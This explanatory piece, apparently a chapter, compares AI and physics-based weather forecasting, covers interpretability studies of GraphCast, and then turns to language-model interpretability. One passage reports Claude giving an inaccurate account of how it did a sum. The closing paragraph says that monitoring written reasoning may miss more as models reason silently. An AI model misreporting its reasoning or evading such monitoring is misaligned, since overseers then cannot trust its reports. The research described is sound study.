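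Developers of AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind model, train them on a score that rewards a realistic spread:

score = average distance from forecasts to outcome − ½ × average distance between forecasts.

Lower scores are better. For the day that will reach either 36°C or 42°C, a large ensemble scores 3 − 0 = 3 if every forecast is 39°C. If half the forecasts are 36°C and half are 42°C, it scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, whichever temperature occurs. Training on this score therefore favours the ensemble that gives a 50% chance of a record.

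Two studies from October 2026 found that such ensembles often beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at forecasting record-breaking weather. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurs, 0 if not). They also counted how often a record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble.

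| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistical correction is a readable model. For each place and lead time, it shifts and rescales the ensemble's average, adds a seasonal term and adjusts the spread:

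corrected variance = γ + δ × ensemble variance,

where γ and δ come from earlier forecasts. It removed most of the outright misses, so many of them came from an ensemble that was biased or too narrow. It did not close the gap in the Brier score.

On 19 July 2022, London broke its temperature record for July. At both 36 and 12 hours ahead, every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was too cool, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

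Wessel and colleagues treated ECMWF's analysis as the truth, which may favour learned models fine-tuned on it. The results were mixed against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Universal Time. But the learned models also did better when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

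Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. Measured against ERA5 at the record boundary, all four beat the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold at every lead time from two to ten days. Two days ahead, their scores for the size and probability of records were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. For wind, three scored 16–19% better and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.

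Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement in heat forecasts two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred. When a record did occur, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ones on a score that covers the whole range of possible outcomes. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but a city preparing for a deadly heatwave also needs to know how hot it will get.

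Each study covers a single year, and neither covers rainfall. Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics-based models are generally better at forecasting record-breaking weather, but their review covers only journal articles, and almost all the tests of record-breaking weather in it used single-forecast models. Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, reports that Zhang and Sebastian Engelke, who led the April study, are now testing ensembles and suspect that these will have similar limits. The October results count against that expectation for heat, but the question is still open for the strongest winds.

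### Running both kinds side by side

Forecasters usually add learned models without switching off the physics-based ones. Zhang and colleagues urge weather services to fund and run both in parallel. "For high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI," Zhang said in KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026). Erich Fischer, another of the researchers, told Tandon the study was a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. When ECMWF (2025) launched AIFS ENS, it said the system would run "side by side" with the physics-based one. Florian Pappenberger, then ECMWF's director of forecasts, had already called the two "complementary" in a statement that GeoGarage (2025) reproduced.

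Simple arithmetic supports the rule. If two forecasts are equally accurate and right on average, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

squared error of their average = squared error of one × (1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts cuts the squared error by 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and by 30% if the correlation is 0.4. Learned models tend to fail on the same events, so averaging one with a physics-based model should usually reduce the error more than averaging it with a second learned model.

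NOAA's HGEFS is built on this idea, and in initial tests it consistently beat both the purely learned and the purely physics-based ensembles, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Other combinations use each model for what it does best. Messori and colleagues report that, before the July 2023 floods in North China, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of the heaviest rain three days ahead when it took the surrounding weather from NOAA's physics-based model, and 8.5 days ahead when it took it from Pangu-Weather.

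Weather services can also check their models far faster than hospitals can check a sepsis alarm, because the outcome of each forecast is known within days. The National Weather Service, part of NOAA, has public websites that show how its learned models compare with observations.

Which forecast is better also depends on how it will be used. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it pays to act when the chance of the event is above C/L. A city that can spend $10,000 on cooling centres to prevent $200,000 of harm should open them at any risk above 5%. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison of HRES and AIFS on this basis. HRES caught more extremes and was worth more where protection was cheap relative to the loss. AIFS raised fewer false alarms and was worth more where protection was expensive.

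## Inside GraphCast: what partial knowledge of a weather model allows

Researchers have started trying to correct GraphCast by editing its internal workings, as modellers edit the code of a physics-based model. Nobody can read its 36.7 million parameters, but some patterns in its internal activity appear wherever there is a cyclone, and editing those patterns makes the forecast storm stronger or weaker. One known fault researchers could try to correct is that GraphCast underestimates how quickly the strongest cyclones intensify.

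GraphCast starts from two states of the atmosphere, the current one and the one six hours earlier. It transfers this information to a mesh of 40,962 points, or nodes, spread over the globe, and stores 512 numbers at each. Sixteen layers update these numbers in turn, with each node receiving information from the nodes it is connected to. A decoder turns the final numbers into weather maps for six hours ahead.

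Researchers call each of the 512 positions a neuron, and a neuron rarely has one clear meaning. Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, present a free program that shows the neurons' activity on a map. In a smaller version of GraphCast, they found that neurons 360 and 464 contributed to two patterns, one that followed large mid-latitude waves and one that followed humidity. They matched the patterns to these weather features by eye, so they offer the matches only as hypotheses.

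### Rewriting activity as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate these mixtures. It rewrites the 512 numbers at a node as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is itself a list of 512 numbers. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used a dictionary of 4,096 features for their main results and allowed at most 32 at any node. In symbols,

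a = TopK(E(v − b))

v = Da + b + e

where v is the activity at a node and b is a fixed offset. E is a table of numbers that gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary entries, so Da adds up the chosen features, each multiplied by its score. The remainder, e, is the part of the activity that the features don't explain.

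Training adjusts E, D and b to make e small on average. MacMillan and Ouellette used the activity in GraphCast's eighth layer over 40 years of weather, which comes to 2.39 billion lists of numbers.

A toy version has two neurons, an offset of zero and a dictionary of three features:

- daylight: (1, 0)
- mountains: (0, 1)
- cyclone: (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the activity at a node is (3.4, 3.7) and the autoencoder may use only one feature, the one with the largest dot product with the activity. The dot products are 3.4 for daylight, 3.7 for mountains and 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5 for cyclone, so it keeps the cyclone feature at strength 5. This accounts for 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) of the activity and leaves e = (0.4, −0.3). Neither neuron alone is enough to identify the cyclone, because a value of about 3 in the first neuron could equally mean strong daylight.

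A small remainder doesn't prove that the dictionary is the right one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activity, which they made by adding up entries from a known dictionary of 3,200. When some entries were much more common than others, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true entries. The TopK kind, which MacMillan and Ouellette used, recovered 43%, mostly the common ones.

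### Features that follow sea ice and cyclones

Many of GraphCast's features rise and fall with the time of day or year. Two of them follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other data, but note that they have shown only a correlation. A simpler explanation is also possible, because GraphCast receives the time of year and each node's position, which are enough to predict the usual extent of the ice. A better test would be whether the features follow the ice in unusual years.

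To find a cyclone feature, the researchers took weather maps on which people had marked the cyclones, and checked how well each feature alone predicted the marked nodes. They scored the predictions by

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

which is 1 for a perfect detector. The best feature scored 0.48 and the best single neuron 0.01. The feature picked out individual storms in all the major ocean basins.

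The contrast is less extreme than it looks. Nodes outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to one, so even a low rate of false alarms makes the F1 score very low. A detector that flagged 90% of the cyclone nodes and only 2% of the others would be quite informative, but its F1 would be 0.009. MacMillan and Ouellette call the neuron's F1 of 0.01 essentially random, which seems too harsh.

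The features' advantage over single neurons also depends on the kind of weather. For atmospheric rivers, narrow bands of air that carry large amounts of water vapour, a single neuron scored 0.30, and the best features scored only somewhat higher. For atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary pressure system obstructs the usual flow of weather, no feature scored above 0.1.

MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random parameters. This control is important because autoencoders often score about as well on untrained language models as on trained ones, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). The untrained GraphCast's features also had daily and yearly cycles, so these cycles are not evidence that GraphCast has learned anything. But the untrained copy's most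 active features mainly marked particular regions of the globe, while the trained model's looked much more like weather. MacMillan and Ouellette judged this by eye. Their comparison would have been more convincing if they had also looked for a cyclone detector in the untrained copy.

### One storm, many features

Unlike a neuron, which is a fixed part of GraphCast, the cyclone feature depends on the autoencoder used to find it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer, changing only the random starting point, and compared them on 205 cyclones. Each autoencoder learned a different dictionary, but all five included a feature that followed the storms' positions. The best such feature in each had a typical F1 between 0.35 and 0.51. In one of the five, different features best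 matched the storm's position and the shape of its pressure field.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how many features share the information about a storm. If pᵢ is a feature's share of the total match, the effective number of features is

1 / Σ pᵢ².

This measure equals n when n features match equally well and the rest don't match at all. In one autoencoder with 3,589 features, it was about 19 for position and 60 for the shape of the pressure field. It was 703 for the storm's strength, but that figure is hard to interpret because a feature that is moderately active in every storm is scored as a partial match even if its activity doesn't follow the storm's strength.

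The match also changed over a storm's life. While Hurricane Dorian was forming in August 2019, the leading feature was weak and covered only part of the storm, but its F1 reached 0.85 once Dorian had intensified. A forecaster who relied on this feature for early warning would probably have been warned late.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in all 16 layers. From the eighth layer onwards, the leading features matched the storm's position six hours later more closely than its current position. This suggests that the network starts to compute the six-hour forecast by about halfway through its layers.

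In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) studied the same process without using features. They took the activity after each layer, used a linear formula to convert it into the form the decoder takes as input, and ran the decoder to produce a weather map. When they skipped all 16 layers, GraphCast's error for most quantities was only 30–70% of the error from assuming the weather stays the same. Some of this accuracy may come from the linear formula, which they had trained to reproduce the final layer's activity.

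Each successive layer improved the forecast. Early layers made broad corrections, and later ones added finer details. In one forecast, the largest corrections to the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, shrank from roughly 30 metres in the first layers to 4 metres near the end. Two other weather models with different designs, Aurora and ArchesWeather, also worked mostly from large scales to small. Beylich and colleagues note that their method doesn't connect these stages to particular parameters.

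### Turning a feature up and down

A feature can match cyclones without affecting the forecast, so MacMillan and Ouellette edited their cyclone feature to see whether the forecast changed. In the toy example, raising the feature by half takes its strength from 5 to 7.5. It then contributes (4.5, 6), and adding back the unexplained part, (0.4, −0.3), gives (4.9, 5.7). Because the unexplained part stays in, the autoencoder's errors don't disturb the forecast. GraphCast then continues its computation from the edited activity.

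The researchers made this edit at every six-hour step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. They tried seven settings, from −50% to +50%. Raising the feature gave stronger winds and a lower central pressure, and lowering it did the opposite. At +50% the storm grew out of control. At the other settings it kept roughly the same track and still died out over land.

They also checked whether the edited storms obeyed the laws of physics. In a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure must roughly balance the effects of the air's circular motion and the earth's rotation:

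g × slope of the pressure surface = v² / r + f·v,

where v is the wind speed, r is the distance from the eye and f depends on latitude. At 29° north, 50 km from the eye, raising the wind from 50 to 55 metres per second requires a slope about 20% steeper. At the moderate settings, GraphCast's winds and pressures changed together in the way this equation requires.

This is good evidence that the feature affects how GraphCast forecasts cyclones, but weaker evidence that the feature itself represents cyclones in a physically accurate way. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that GraphCast's later layers may correct the edited activity, which could also produce realistic storms.

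Similar edits work in at least one other weather model, a small one called SONNY. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, found a feature in SONNY for typhoons in the western Pacific. Changing single features shifted the model's temperature forecasts by up to 3°C in the matching regions.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder to test more specific features on seven cyclones that had intensified rapidly. One feature was associated with convection, the rising of warm, moist air, and another with low-level vorticity, the spin of the air near the surface. These labels are correlational, because Gu and Last assigned them by checking which conditions were unusually strong where each feature was active.

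They edited each feature near the storm according to

new strength = f + (α − 1) × max(f − f_normal, 0),

where f is the feature's current strength and f_normal is its usual strength there on storm-free days. If a storm has raised a feature from 2 to 6, setting α to 0 returns it to 2 and setting α to 2 raises it to 10.

Returning the convection feature to normal reduced the fall in the storm's central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and doing the same to the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. (Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa.) As a control, Gu and Last returned to normal features that are active about as often worldwide but have no link to the storm, which reduced the fall by less than 0.1 hPa.

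This control is too easy to pass. Inside the storms, the comparison features had only about 2% of the activity of the convection features, so returning them to normal hardly changed anything. A fairer control would change the activity by the same amount in a random direction. Gu and Last ran that control only for three convection features as a group, not individually.

### An important feature with no physical meaning

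MacMillan and Ouellette noticed that some features stayed at particular nodes of GraphCast's mesh and seemed unrelated to the weather there. Gu and Last tested for this by rotating the global weather to different longitudes. Six features stayed in place at all five angles they tried.

Removing one of the six mesh features raised the 48-hour forecast error in the height of the 500 hPa surface by 1.50 metres, or 19%, averaged over six starting dates. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but followed the shape of the land had almost no effect. Several of the other mesh features also had little effect. The vorticity feature, which has a clear physical label, had a large effect on cyclones but hardly changed the global error.

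Gu and Last suggest that mesh features may help GraphCast pass information between regions. Only some nodes have long-range connections, so the network may need to treat those nodes differently. But they found that removing one mesh feature hardly changed the effects of amplifying the vorticity feature.

Alternatively, setting this feature to zero may disrupt the later layers, which have always received it at the same nodes, even if it carries no information about the day's weather. Replacing it with its average value would help to tell these explanations apart. In either case, an audit of only the features with recognisable names would have missed one that GraphCast's forecasts depend on.

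### Correcting storms that are forecast too weak

Gu and Last also tried to correct GraphCast's weak storms by amplifying the convection and vorticity features. They measured the typical error in each storm's lowest pressure as it intensified, using ERA5 as the truth.

Amplifying the convection feature cut the error by a median of 51% when the researchers used the best setting, α, for each storm. But they could identify that setting only after seeing how the storm had turned out. The best α was 1.5 for Typhoon Haishen and 2.5 for Ida, and an α of 3 made the error for Haishen more than three times its original size.

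A forecaster would have to choose the setting from earlier storms. Gu and Last imitated this by giving each storm the setting that worked best on the other six. They also tried ordinary bias correction, which adds the average shortfall in the other six storms to the forecast pressure at each lead time. The table gives the errors in hPa.

| Storm | Unmodified | Convection, best setting in hindsight | Convection, setting from other storms | Vorticity, setting from other storms | Bias correction |
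|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

With settings from other storms, amplifying convection slightly improved five of the seven forecasts but made those for Haishen and Haiyan much worse. The median error was higher than with no change. Gu and Last doubled three convection features at once on five Southern Hemisphere storms, with better results. The error fell by 5–70% in four storms and rose by 9% in the fifth.

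The vorticity feature was much more dependable. The same setting, α = 3, came out best every time and improved all seven forecasts. It was the highest setting tested, so a higher one might do better. Bias correction had a slightly lower median error and beat the vorticity feature on four of the seven storms, but seven storms are too few to say which is better.

Gu and Last point out that the comparison favours bias correction, which they fitted only to storms that had intensified rapidly. Forecasts of such storms will look too weak on average even if forecasts are unbiased across all storms, for the same reason that forecasts of record-hot days look too cool. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which storms will intensify, and either method might make forecasts of the other storms too strong.

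Amplifying a feature inside GraphCast does have the advantage of changing the whole storm, including its winds and rain, while bias correction changes only the reported pressure. But Gu and Last scored only the pressure, so nobody yet knows whether the rest of the forecast improves.

ERA5 also makes strong cyclones too weak, because its grid is too coarse to capture their centres. For these seven storms, its lowest pressures were more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) notes that ERA5 also underestimates cyclones' strongest winds. An edit that made GraphCast match ERA5 perfectly would therefore still leave the forecast cyclones far too weak.

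The edits show that GraphCast's forecasts of a storm's strength depend partly on activity linked to convection and spin, but not why GraphCast makes storms too weak. Training on squared error, which also helps make forecasts of record heat too mild, may be part of the reason. Suppose a storm adds 20 metres per second to the wind in one grid cell. A forecast that puts the storm in the next cell has a squared error of 400 in each of the two cells, or 800 in total, while a forecast with no storm has an error of 400. Forecasting a weaker storm therefore lowers the expected squared error when the exact position is uncertain.

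NOAA addressed this double penalty when it adapted GraphCast to build AIGFS. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the developers replaced the squared error at each grid point with a different training measure to improve forecasts of hurricane strength. They could make this change without knowing which features inside GraphCast track cyclones.

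## Large language models: how much has been explained

GraphCast is much smaller than a modern language model, a network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 32.8 billion parameters, roughly 900 times as many as GraphCast. A person who looked at each one for a second, without stopping, would need about 1,040 years. Some open models have more than a trillion parameters.

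Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, a typical figure for English, that is 27 trillion words. Someone who read 240 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 640,000 years to read them all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rarely publish how much text they use to train their best models.

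A huge dataset doesn't always need a huge model, as the town's electricity demand showed. But text is full of separate facts, such as the names of capital cities, and a model that answers questions about them has to store them somehow. Anthropic writes on its research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that nobody really knows how these models work internally, but its researchers have traced how a model arrives at some particular answers.

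### Tracing one answer

Most language models are transformers, like the small network that learned modular addition, but with many attention layers and neuron layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, diagrams of how parts of a model influence one another as it predicts a single word. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller commercial models.

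The method starts with a more readable substitute for the neuron layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike the sparse autoencoder that MacMillan and Ouellette used on GraphCast, which only rewrites activity as features, a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It takes what goes into a neuron layer and predicts what comes out:

a_ℓ = f(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

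Here x_ℓ is the activity that enters layer ℓ. As in the autoencoder, E_ℓ scores the features and f sets low scores to zero, which gives the feature strengths a_ℓ. The tables D turn these strengths into ŷ_ℓ, an estimate of the layer's output. A feature can contribute to its own layer and to every later one, so researchers don't have to trace copies of the same feature from layer to layer. Training brings ŷ_ℓ close to the real output while keeping few features active at once. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

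To explain one answer, the researchers do the following:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity, including which earlier words each attention layer draws on.
2. They run the substitute on the same prompt, holding attention at the recorded values. Wherever its output differs from the original's, they add the difference back as an "error term", so that the final answer is identical.
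3. They calculate how much each active feature influences every later one. With attention and a rescaling step held fixed, this is the feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection.
4. They delete features and links that hardly affect the answer, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
5. They turn groups of features up or down in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

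One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude correctly completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital. Both groups fed into features that favour the word "Austin". The table shows the calculation in step 3 for one of those features, with invented numbers.

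| Source | Strength | Connection weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Naming a capital | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dallas | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error terms | | | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

The real graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude seems to have combined two steps of reasoning with a remembered association.

To test the two-step account, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those from a question about the state containing Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Features from a question about Savannah produced "Atlanta", and features from one about the empire containing Thessaloniki produced "Constantinople", although the researchers had to amplify the features more for places outside the United States. These results would be hard to explain if Claude had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

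Another graph covered the sum 36 + 59. One group of features computed the approximate size of the answer and another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's own account of its reasoning can therefore have little connection to the computation that produced the answer.

### What the graphs leave out

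The error terms guarantee that the graph's answer matches the model's. Without them, the substitute's most likely next word matched the original's for only about half of a varied set of prompts. Researchers can measure an error term's size and what it influences, but they can't label it, so they don't know whether it contains an important mechanism or a lot of unrelated detail.

Small unexplained shares also compound over a chain of steps. In the invented table, 80% of the feature's input comes from labelled sources. If that held at each of three steps, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence on the answer would pass through labelled features at every step. A proof based on such a graph would have to hold even if the remaining 49% had the worst possible effect on the answer.

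Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, the graphs covered only part of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph also can't show why the model used one word and not another. Suppose someone asks when the Second World War ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A graph may show that the model copied the letter B from the list, but not why it picked that line. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, extends the method to attention.

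Another way to judge a substitute is by how much it worsens the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024) estimated this for the best sparse autoencoders then available in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Inserting one at a single layer usually made a language model predict about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

Bushnaq prefers this comparison because the usual measure, loss, makes the damage look small. OpenAI estimated early on that loss is proportional to training computation to the power of −0.05. On that curve, cutting the computation to a tenth raises loss by only 12%. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, replied that the right curve for a given model is hard to find, so the conversion from loss to computation is rough.

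### Disappointing results on practical tasks

An incomplete list of features might still be good enough for practical work. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on detecting harmful requests (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*). They compared detectors made from sparse features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw activity fitted to labelled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on types of request missing from its training examples. The detectors that used a few sparse features did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

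Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets. They included cases with few examples, wrong labels or distribution shift, where one might expect a readable list of features to help most. Sparse features did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

These results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect something people can already label. They are weaker evidence against using the autoencoders to search for problems nobody has thought of, since a probe needs examples of what it is meant to find. A good list of features would be valuable for that search only if the features match what the model computes.

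### The argument that single neurons are readable

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought single neurons were too confusing to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". A well-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The main explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons can represent each concept by a combination of neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts.

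Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now explains the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

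Cammarata also retrained the image classifier with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved version. This is good evidence that the original layer was unreadable for some reason other than a shortage of neurons.

Cammarata proposes that when a neuron in a language model has apparently unrelated functions, one often developed from another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined two unrelated functions.

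A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles makes neurons look simpler, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata warns that the percentages also depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job.

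In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model has triggers that look unrelated, but it adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

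This only partly supports Cammarata, because a neuron could pass Shone and Dunlap's test even if it contributed one concept at one time and an unrelated concept at another. A person would need to know about both concepts to understand the neuron.

Researchers can also trace answers through neurons instead of transcoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that an explanation needs about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. For questions like the one about Dallas, they found small groups of neurons that handled the step from city to state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Because neurons are parts of the original model, nobody has to train a substitute first.

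### Testing the labels

Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), provides measurements that Cammarata's essay lacked. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small groups of neurons and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activity in those groups, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They call this modest, but on the rough curve above, cutting the training computation by 44% would raise the loss by the same amount.

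They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Another model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most flagged passages can be false positives if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000, and the model catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only about 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. Most of the Epic sepsis alarm's alerts were false for the same reason.

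In a harder test, the researchers silenced a neuron, then put back activity that a model had guessed, word by word, from the neuron's description. For strong activity, this repaired 73% of the damage that they thought such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions capture what drives the neurons and don't just summarise a few examples. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

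The measurements above all come from one model. In November 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the silencing test to 23 open models. It reports how many neurons each model had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
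| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose steeply. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of active neurons understated the share needed, because Tigges and colleagues had excluded from the test one group of neurons that is always switched on. When inneratom-ai included that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

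### Whether larger models are easier to understand

Cammarata makes the surprising claim that larger models can be easier to understand. In a small image model, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger model has several neurons that each respond to a specific kind and are easier to label. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. Goodfire reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters.

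This could be right even though the number of neurons per token goes up, because each neuron in a larger model may be easier to describe. The larger model helps someone who wants to know whether it has a neuron for a certain topic, but explaining exactly why it produced a particular word means considering 286,000 neurons instead of 14,000.

The same distinction helps explain why estimates of progress are so far apart. Cammarata's 90% measures something different from the estimate by Jacob Hilton of ARC, the group that studies very small networks, who, according to *Media Monitor*, replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

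Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.64 million in total. At one minute per neuron, a person working 2,000 hours a year could label them all in 14 years, and AI agents could do it much sooner. The label "Titanic" describes roughly when one neuron is active, but it doesn't explain how that neuron's 15,360 parameters make it active, or what the rest of the model does with the result. Nearly a quarter of the model's parameters aren't in neurons, and most of these control attention.

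ARC's standard, working out a network's accuracy without running examples, is much stricter than labelling, and nobody has met it even for the 432-parameter network. If Cammarata is right, that failure might be a poor guide to language models, because a network with only 16 neurons has to use each one for several purposes. But nobody has yet met the standard for larger models either, despite their readable neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier, *Media Monitor* reports.

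Lillicrap and Kording's argument about Go gives another reason for doubt. If a model's skill comes from a very long tail of facts and rules, a person can read any one of them but never hold enough in mind to predict what the model will do. Cammarata's evidence doesn't really contradict this, because a model can be readable in every part and still be too large to read in full.

A complete explanation may not need to be short enough for one person to take in. Nobody has read all the code of a physics-based weather model, but specialists can find and correct the part they need. With readable neurons, researchers might eventually be able to do the same for language models, but they would have to know how the neurons interact as well as what each one responds to.

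Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey attributes the change mainly to urgency, and does not base it on a claim that full understanding is impossible. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic has also had to investigate real cases of unwanted behaviour.

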